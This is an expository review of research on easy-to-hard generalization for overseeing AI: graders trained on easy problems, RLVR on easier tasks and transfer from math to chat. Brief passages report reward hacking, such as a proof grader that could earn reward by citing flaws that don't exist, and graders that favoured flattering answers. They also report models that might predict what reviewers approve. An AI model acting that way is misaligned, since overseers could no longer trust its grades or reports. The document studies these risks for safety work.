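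Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human ratings were hiding a weaker effect. They took published results for thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated difficulty with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the observed pattern of right and wrong answers under the formula

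$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta-\beta)$$

Here σ is the same function that relates reward scores to annotators' choices in RLHF. A model whose ability is two points above a question's difficulty has about an 88% chance of answering it correctly. Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins, trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine.

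Gains were largest in the difficulty bins next to the training bin and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than without the training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on neighbouring bins, but the gains faded quickly in the harder half. The pattern was broadly similar for seven models from two families, although on GSM8K there was moderate transfer for one family and little for the other.

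The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no further training. The models Kordi and colleagues used had already been instruction-tuned, so they had less to gain from more examples. On ARC, where each bin held only 117 questions, almost no training bin helped any test bin, so that result shows little about the effect of difficulty. The MMLU-Pro result is more informative because training did help there, and how much it helped depended on the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions. It also fits the decline from 74% to 57% that Hase and colleagues saw over their widest gap.

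Neither study used reinforcement learning, and both mostly measured whether a model that answers questions could answer harder ones. Another approach is to train the grader on easy problems.

### Grading harder solutions

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the idea that judging a solution is easier than writing one. If so, a grader trained on easy problems might still be reliable on problems where a generator, the model that writes solutions, has begun to fail. They tested this on MATH, a set of competition math problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Training included the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but at most the questions for levels 4 and 5.

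Sun and colleagues first trained Llemma, a language model for mathematics, to imitate worked solutions to the easy problems. They then trained a grader on solutions to the same problems. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is right. The researchers tried both and a combination.

The grader can then help on hard problems in two ways. One is to choose among solutions that the generator has already written. In weighted voting, the generator writes many solutions *y*, each ending in an answer *a*, and the chosen answer is the one whose solutions have the highest total score:

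$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} \text{score}(y_i)$$

Suppose three solutions answer 12 and the grader scores each at 0.2, while two answer 15 and score 0.7 each. A majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15, by 1.4 to 0.6. The grader also provides the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself.

Using the grader to choose among solutions worked well. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five levels, when the grader chose among 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting had reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data, but with only 256 solutions, which may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues found that the grader's advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder levels.

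There was a similar effect in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each harder problem, and a grader trained on introductory problems picked one. The model solved 10.7% of interview-level problems this way, compared with 3.3% when it wrote one program. It also solved 3 of 100 competition problems, compared with none.

The best-known figure from the paper is 34.0%, the score of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500 after reinforcement learning. It slightly exceeds the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. The results by level give a different impression:

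| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitation of solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| DPO on easy questions, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all questions, with the grader | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |
| PPO on easy questions, answer check only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
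| PPO on all questions, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DPO (direct preference optimization) are two methods of training a model on scores or preferences. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard (levels 4 and 5). At its best, the model solved 26 more problems than it did after imitating easy solutions, of which 23 were easy and 3 were hard. A gain of 3 in 262 could easily be chance.

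The two DPO results are the most direct test of whether the grader can be used to train a model on hard problems. Adding the hard questions, for which the grader trained on easy problems supplied the only reward, lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The two PPO results do not isolate this effect because the second run added both the grader and the hard questions. Sun and colleagues picked the best version of each model by its accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, so the withheld answers had some influence on the outcome.

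This small model may have been too weak for a fair test, since even imitating solutions to hard problems did not help it on levels 4 and 5. The paper gives good evidence that a grader trained on easy problems can pick out correct solutions to harder ones, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning against such a grader improves a policy on hard problems.

### Whether checking stays easier than solving

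*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) measured how much less accurate the selected answers are when a grader's training leaves out hard problems. The grader estimates the probability that each solution's final answer is correct, and a vote weighted by those estimates selects among 16 solutions. On 184 hard geometry problems, majority voting was right 42.9% of the time. A grader trained only on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and graders whose training included hard problems averaged 53.4%.

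The grader trained on easy problems therefore supplied about 3.3 of the 10.5 available points, or 31%. Using a similar calculation, Hase and colleagues usually found at least 70% for models that answer questions. The 31% comes from a single training run, and the 3.3-point gain amounts to six problems. Still, the grader had helped by a similar amount on easier problems, 3.6 or 5.4 points depending on the generator. It seems to have kept most of its skill when applied to hard problems, but it lacked the extra skill that training on hard problems would have given it.

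Yue and Qu found another weakness on a separate set of 441 harder problems. The correct answer appeared among the 16 solutions for 68.9% of the problems, but voting with a grader trained on all levels selected it for only 38.0%. The grader did especially badly when the correct answer appeared just once or twice. Developers would most need a good grader in these cases, because majority voting is unlikely to find the answer.

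Problem difficulty may affect graders because they often check a solution by solving the problem themselves. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models that judge other models' answers reject more correct answers as problems get harder, while their ability to catch wrong ones does not change consistently. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were given. On hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

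A grader that works this way has little advantage over a generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) accordingly found a strong correlation between models' accuracy at solving a type of task and their accuracy at checking it. Some tasks were easier to check relative to how hard they were to solve. Sudoku was one of them because, like factoring, it has a shortcut for checking answers that matrix multiplication lacks.

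*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and each model then graded its own steps. On almost all problems, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

That comparison sets a low bar. If only 30% of a model's steps are right, a grader that rejects every step grades 70% of them correctly without understanding any. The result is more impressive where most steps are right, because rejecting everything would do badly and accepting everything would only match the model's share of correct steps.

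A grader can also judge an answer correctly without recognising whether the reasoning supports it. Yue and Qu had another language model, GPT-5.4, review 195 solutions that ended in the correct number, and it accepted only 12 as following from the premises. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. Only about 12% of the rejections depended on details, such as orientation, that the written problem did not specify. The most common faults were invented geometric relations and theorems applied without their required conditions.

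### Labelling proofs that take experts time to check

A proof cannot be checked by its final number, because the reasoning is the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on final answers had raised language models' scores on some mathematics competitions from poor to near-perfect within a year, yet the same models often wrote invalid proofs and judged them valid. The DeepSeek researchers trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

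They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The grader wrote an analysis of each proof and then gave a score *s′*. Its reward depended on the distance from the expert's score *s*:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

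Under this reward, the grader could earn full marks for giving a wrong proof a low score even if the flaw it cited did not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the grader's analyses as well, trained a second grader on those ratings, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second one's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these averages come from the second grader's own ratings.

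The first grader then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became subtler, and experts needed longer to find them. The researchers eventually replaced the experts' labels with an automatic procedure:

1. The grader analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the model makes several further assessments of whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
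3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Experts also graded the final system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

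The expert grades matter more than the high scores from the system's own grader, because training against a grader that misses serious errors could have produced proofs that passed its checks but that mathematicians judged wrong. That mostly did not happen on these competition problems. However, the experiment was not a clean test of easy-to-hard generalization, because Shao and colleagues did not restrict the expert labels to easy problems.

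Repeated checking is powerful when the grader has some chance of seeing each flaw. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one analysis finds a certain flaw 20% of the time and that the analyses are independent. The chance that 64 of them all miss it is

$$0.8^{64} \approx 0.0000006$$

Repeated grading does not help if the grader never recognises a particular kind of flaw, just as extra reviewers do not help if they all share the same mistaken assumption. A proof with that flaw will receive a score of 1, and the next grader will learn from the wrong label. The researchers could look for such errors because they had mathematicians who could read the proofs. The experiment shows that a model can take over work that is slow for experts, but it provides less evidence about proofs with errors that the experts would also miss.

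### Changes other than difficulty

A grader may handle harder examples well and fail when the examples change in another way. Among the 69 shifts that Clymer and colleagues tested in 2023, graders performed best when the subject or format changed. For instance, graders trained on ordinary Python and tested on a version with altered rules reached 96% of the accuracy that the same model could reach with training on the altered version. Clymer and colleagues also tested changes of quality. In one of these tests, the grader learned from comparisons between programs with one bug and programs with at least four, then had to pick the better of two higher-quality programs. They chose this as an analogy for grading work above the level people can judge.

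Going from easy to hard also sometimes failed. Their 15 most difficult test pairs include shifts from easy to hard programming problems and from easy to hard general instructions.

The clearest failures came on questions designed to test whether graders preferred answers that followed the instruction or answers of the kind people usually like. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, they preferred the right one. They also favoured answers that flattered the user or repeated common misconceptions. Larger models generalized better across changes in subject and difficulty, but on average they were no better on these questions.

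Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for similar failures. They compared methods that train on easy labelled examples with methods that use no labels, and used the labels for hard problems only to measure performance. Their easy-to-hard method fits a linear classifier to a model's activations on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the classifier will pick up a general signal of truth.

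In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the researchers added a line saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Another test used politicians' statements and similar claims from a fact-checking website. The task in the prompt was to judge whether each statement was factually correct, but the easy-to-hard classifier's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Almost every other method had the same problem. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature stands out most in the model's activations. In ordinary benchmarks that feature is often truth, which could make the methods look more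 reliable than they are.

The easy-to-hard method had one clear success. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when at least 99% of the available examples were safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard classifier gave a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a malicious one 87% of the time, and no other method without labels for the task exceeded 75%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the easy-to-hard classifier did so only 67% of the time.

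These experiments used simple classifiers and prompts, and the models did not reason in writing before they answered. A model that did might disregard a character's agreement as irrelevant to a sum. The political example is harder to dismiss, because a developer who could not check the statements would have had no way to notice the mistake.

### Who found the hidden problems hard

"Hard" meant something different in almost every one of these studies, and only some of the hidden labels would have been difficult for people to supply.

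| Study | What made the test problems hard | Position of people |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human measures, such as school grade and number of steps | Harder for people, but people had labelled them reliably |
| Sun and colleagues | Competition level | Hard for many people to solve, with known answers |
| Clymer and colleagues | Fewer English speakers could judge the answers, or the questions were misleading | People could judge the answers |
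| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of language models tended to fail | Hard for models, and often not for people |
| Shao and colleagues | Subtle errors in long proofs | Slow to check, but within experts' ability |
| Yue and Qu | Harder tiers of a geometry collection | Known answers that a program could match |
| Canavan and colleagues | Features more prominent than truth, or few examples of one kind | Known answers for all factual questions |

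Kordi and colleagues show that human measures of difficulty can be poor predictors of which problems models find hard. On the MATH problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. The strongest positive correlation they found for any human measure was 0.56, for answer length, also on MATH. If a model does well on questions that only models find hard, people could have supervised it on those questions directly.

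*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) matches the supervision problem more closely because it includes a task on which pretrained models are far better than people. Five annotators supplied labels, and their estimated accuracy on the test questions was 60%. A method that used no human labels reached 80%, as high as training on correct labels. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability.

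This is evidence that a model can perform well where human judgement is poor, provided that it already has the relevant concept and something makes it use that concept. The method did not start from reliable labels on easier examples, so this is not easy-to-hard generalization. The same researchers also built a task that their method could not do, in which they defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun". That rule was unrelated to the model's existing concept of a good poem, and the model could not learn it without labels.

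## Reinforcement learning on easier problems, tested on harder ones

Most experiments that withheld hard answers adapted a model with labelled examples or trained a grader on easy problems, whereas reasoning models learn by RLVR. Since 2025, several groups have used RLVR to train models on easier problems only, then tested them on harder ones to see how far the improvement extended.

### Harder versions, new combinations and new methods

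In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at graded levels of complexity and compute the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. In the simplest test, the model trained on levels 1 and 2 of a problem family and then faced higher levels of the same family. The second test required it to combine two skills it had practised separately. In the third, the problems looked familiar, but the method it had practised failed or became impractically long.

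| Test | Score before training | Gain on the kind of problem trained on | Gain on the harder or altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, harder versions | 30% | +61 points | +53 points |
| Geometry, harder versions | under 15% | +31 points | +8 points |
| Greatest common factor, level 3 | 6% | not stated | +4 points |
| Greatest common factor, level 5 | 3% | not stated | none |
| Matrix rank, new method needed | 70% on the altered problems | +56 points | −30 points |

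A developer who could grade only levels 1 and 2 would have improved the model a great deal on harder logic puzzles but little on harder geometry, and could not have known this in advance. More supervision did not always help. When Sun, Hu and colleagues trained a model on levels 1 to 4 of the common-factor problems, its accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%, so the missing labels were evidently not what limited it.

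The model had more trouble combining skills. After practising finding roots of polynomials and greatest common factors of integers, it was no better at finding the greatest common factor of two polynomials. Practising other pairs of skills mostly brought small gains, although one gain reached 15 points. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy usually stayed near zero.

The matrix result is the most worrying for supervision. Someone with labels only for the familiar kind of problem would have seen a 56-point improvement without knowing that accuracy on the altered problems had fallen from 70% to 40%. The model had come to rely more on a method that worked during training. It had not learned to exploit a faulty grader, since the check was exact.

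These gains come from a small model trained on 1,000 problems, so their sizes may not carry over to current reasoning models. Their order is more informative, with the largest gains on harder versions of a familiar problem and the smallest on problems that needed a new method.

### Longer chains of easy problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made hard problems by chaining easy ones. They used the answer to one GSM8K word problem as a quantity in the next, so a wage calculated in the first problem might become the price of a wallet in the second. They checked only the final answer. Training started with single problems and moved in stages to chains of up to five, with 200 examples per stage.

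The following table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, after each stage. An asterisk marks chains longer than any the model had trained on.

| Longest chain in training | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 | Length 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 39.4%* | 18.4%* | 3.0%* | 2.1%* | 0.3%* |
| 2 | 56.2% | 28.6%* | 12.1%* | 6.3%* | 1.3%* |
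| 3 | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6%* | 8.6%* | 3.3%* |
| 4 | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | 9.2%* | 3.5%* |
| 5 | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5%* |

We can calculate the supervision gap recovered (SGR) from these figures. At length 4, training on chains of up to three problems recovered (15.55 − 6.70)/(18.23 − 6.70), or 77%, of the gain from training that included length 4. Training on chains of up to two recovered 46%. Training on single problems alone lowered accuracy, giving an SGR of −33%. The longer curricula also had more training steps, which probably exaggerates these differences. Still, the decline in SGR as the gap between training and test lengths grows resembles what Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues found without reinforcement learning.

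Training on single problems did not help much because a chain requires more than solving each part. The untrained model answered 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or about 69%, of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, which a model can't practise on problems that have no earlier result to carry forward.

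Starting with long chains also failed. If the policy made eight attempts at each length-5 chain and succeeded 3.6% of the time, all eight would fail on about 75% of chains, and the policy would learn nothing from those. At length 2, with a success rate of 35%, all eight would fail on only about 3% of chains.

Training on chains also helped on competition mathematics. Accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. That is only about one and a half more correct answers, though Motwani and colleagues describe it as a 2.06-fold improvement. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2% after training on chains, and to 66.2% after training on single problems.

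This method has some promise for oversight because a developer can build harder problems with reliable answers by chaining easier ones together. However, a patient person could check any of these chains one step at a time. They are a reasonable model of tasks that are simply too long for people to supervise, such as reviewing a very long series of simple actions, but not of tasks where people would misjudge an individual step.

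### Grading the parts of a task

People may often be able to grade the parts of a task but not the whole, as when a reviewer understands each function in a program but not how thousands of them interact. Training a model only on the parts people can grade may not teach it to do the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on individual skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did help with the individual skills. The paper also notes that individual skills can be easier to supervise.

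Once a model has some practice at combining skills, it can often solve problems that require more complex combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) added problems built from two others to the training data and tested models on problems built from three. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures, though the model remained unreliable on some deeply nested ones.

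Studies disagree about where the initial ability to combine skills comes from. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on three- to five-part problems improved models that had seen worked two-part examples. Models that had only the separate skills did not improve, even though the training rewarded correct answers to the combined problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach composition when a model has the component skills. If a few worked combinations are necessary, people would have to understand at least some small combinations well enough to demonstrate them.

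### What else was in the training data

These experiments kept the harder tiers out of reinforcement learning. Developers of commercial models have no reason to exclude hard problems if they have the answers, and we can learn little from a model trained on hard problems about how well it would have performed after training only on easy ones.

It is unclear how much the hard problems contribute. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the hardest two of five difficulty levels scored best on a test balanced across all five. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, apparently because very hard problems diluted the useful signal. The results may differ partly because "hard" can mean hard for people or hard for the model.

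Pretraining is harder to control because the data may include the test problems or close variants. AIME 2024 took place some months before the release of the Qwen2.5 models, and AIME 2025 after it. In the experiment with chained problems, accuracy on the 2025 questions rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%. The 2025 questions may have been harder, but the contrast with 2024 is what one would expect if some of the 2024 material was in the pretraining data. Programs that generate fresh problems, as in *OMEGA*, prevent the model from memorizing particular answers, although the pretraining data may still cover the general method.

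OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 very difficult math problems with checkable answers, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score on the original set was about 5% in July 2025. Astra's score is strong evidence of mathematical ability, but it is not a clean test of whether training on easier problems transfers to harder ones, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data and Astra may have trained on many problems of similar difficulty with known answers.

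### Whether training adds ability or draws it out

Even with both confounds removed, success on harder problems might come from ability that the model had before reinforcement learning began. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

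$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. If training raises its pass@1 to 50%, the model finds the answer far more often, but it could already find it before training.

Yue and colleagues found roughly that pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Another version of the model, trained on GSM8K and MATH, solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when given many attempts. The base model solved 23, including all 19. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but can reduce the range of problems it can solve.

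A model can be right by luck if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They could reach a verdict on the base model for six problems, and for five of those they found at least one valid line of reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is very unlikely. They also claim that the trained model's reasoning already lay within the base model's range of likely outputs, but this has less support because they compared output probabilities on only two AIME problems.

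One reply is that they looked at the wrong problems. Pretraining already covers a great deal of ordinary mathematics and programming, so little is left for further training to add. Motwani and colleagues tested chains of six to eight problems, on which the base model almost always failed. Their trained model stayed well ahead of the base model even at pass@128, but a model trained only on single problems did not.

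*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on several programming tasks, models made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had discovered new procedures. The pattern doesn't establish that, because it would also appear if a model could already find a solution once in several thousand attempts. Training would rarely have a success to reinforce at first, but each success would make the next more likely, so progress would start slowly and then accelerate.

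Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on only artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew what the models had already seen. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems in one of four ranges of operation counts and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

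On problems of 2 to 10 operations, no version of the training improved pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations improved it by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. Progress stalled when the training problems required 7 to 10 operations, which the model had largely mastered, or 17 to 20, which it could almost never solve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability when the problems are just beyond what it can do reliably.

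They also varied how much of a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers in both settings at every problem length. The model still failed in the new setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the model eventually solved problems of up to 20 operations. Exact checks on the hard problems therefore helped only after the model had learned the basics, for which a small number of simple examples was enough.

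Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail in all of 1,024 attempts, so a researcher who stops there may call success after training a new ability, when 100,000 attempts would have shown that the model already had it. The evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues on familiar mathematics and their critics on long combinations of simple steps.

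### Whether drawing out ability would be enough

A method that only drew out existing ability could still be very valuable for oversight. If a check exists, a developer can collect 256 answers from the base model and use the check to find the correct one. Those answers are much less useful without a check, because the developer does not know which to believe. The developer then has to rely on the model's chosen answer, which RLVR makes right more often.

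In these experiments, training on easier problems did not improve accuracy on harder ones enough to make the answers trustworthy. After the training by Yue and colleagues, 72% of single answers on the held-out competition problems were still wrong. The 18-point improvement closed about 31% of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and its pass@256. Calculating this percentage, like calculating SGR, requires an answer key.

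The finding that training works best at the edge of a model's ability raises another problem. As models improve, more of the tasks that people can grade will become easy for the models, and in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rewards on easy tasks added no new ability. This may not matter if pretraining has already supplied the ability needed for harder work. Reliable supervision on easy tasks would then only have to bring that ability out.

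It would also have to get the model to judge correctly rather than predict what reviewers would approve. The pass@*k* results cannot show which of these the model would do, because they establish only that at least one of its attempts is correct.

Checking easy problems more thoroughly may help somewhat on harder ones. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct final answers on problems of 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 on problems of 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Their program could verify each step because it had generated the problem, but for less artificial work, somebody has to judge the steps.

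Finally, solving harder problems may require skill in choosing an approach rather than in carrying one out. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research in which reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at executing solutions they already knew how to plan, while weak planning still limited them on more novel problems. A developer could rely on such a model's calculations but have little reason to trust its choice of which calculation to make.

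## From checkable training to open-ended tasks

All the harder problems in these reinforcement-learning experiments had answers that a program could check. The results don't show whether the gains extend to work that can't be checked this way, such as giving advice or writing a report. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, asks how far improvement in automatically graded areas will carry over to other tasks. The forum essay *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalize meaningfully beyond domains where checking is easy. Researchers can test that prediction by training a model on problems with checkable answers and then scoring it on open-ended requests.

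### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

A model trained by RLVR on mathematics differs from one trained by RLHF on conversation in both its training prompts and what its reward measured. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without instruction training, and used PPO with 5,000 prompts and the same settings.

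The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering) with stored answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the whole response without access to a stored answer.

Yin and colleagues measured open-ended ability on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and corrects the win rate for judges' preference for longer text. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison with an older version of GPT-4 on 500 requests. Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the responses on both. MATH500 and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, have exact checks.

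| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
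| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. Chat training raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, although only about 4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Training with the exact check gave slightly better results on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% on AIME against 11.7% for chat training.

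Both choices mattered on the open-ended benchmarks. Replacing the check with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 points when they came from many subjects. This is probably because a reward model can find little difference in quality between two correct solutions to a competition problem, but a good deal between two explanations of an economic idea.

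Training on more checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 230,000 questions with stored answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

### How both sides can use the result

In this experiment, mathematics is a training proxy, an easier-to-grade task that developers train on in the hope that performance will carry over to the task that matters. People who expect it to carry over can point to the rise from 4.3 to 29.9. The judge chose the model's answers to ordinary requests far more often after training, even though the reward depended only on final answers to mathematics problems. But a reward model and chat prompts brought the score to 61.2, which others can cite as evidence that mathematics is a special case.

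Dividing the gain from mathematics training by the gain from training on chat directly gives a figure much like the SGR. On AlpacaEval 2, it is (29.9 − 4.3)/(61.2 − 4.3), or 45%. The table below gives this figure for the three models that Yin and colleagues trained, along with the corresponding figure for transfer from chat to mathematics.

| Starting model | Mathematics training's share of the chat gain, AlpacaEval 2 | Same, Arena-Hard | Chat training's share of the mathematics gain, MATH500 |
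|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% | 90% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% | 113% |

The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and mathematics training raised its score only from 20.8 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.0 to 27.2 on Arena-Hard. Chat training raised those scores to 35.1 and 45.9, so the model still had room to improve. Its small gains from mathematics training suggest that much of the Qwen models' gain came from learning to answer requests at all. Qwen3-4B-Base ran on until it hit the length limit in 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses before mathematics training and in 3.2% afterward.

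The comparison with Llama has limits, however, because the model is smaller and from another family. Mathematics training also raised its MATH500 score by only 3.2 points, so there was less improvement to carry over. The Qwen models learned more than how to format and finish their answers. On MATH500, their share of responses with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format were rare from the start.

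The timing of the gains also suggests a limited effect. A third of the way through mathematics training, the 4-billion-parameter model had reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and the remaining two-thirds added less than 3 points. With chat training, the model had reached 42.4 by the same stage and went on to reach 61.2.

In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, training a model on mathematics and then chat did no better than training it on chat alone, which suggests that mathematics taught it little about open-ended work that chat prompts could not. The model trained on both scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the chat-only model, but 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, where the chat-only model scored 61.2. Training on chat first and mathematics second also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score, to 52.2, and left the Arena-Hard score almost unchanged. These are single runs and the two benchmarks give different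 results, but neither shows much benefit from adding mathematics to chat training.

A simpler explanation for transfer in both directions is that the base models already had much of the ability these benchmarks measure, and several kinds of reinforcement learning brought it out. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' conclusion from repeated attempts at mathematics problems. If so, it may have mattered little that the training problems were checkable.

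### What a chat benchmark can measure

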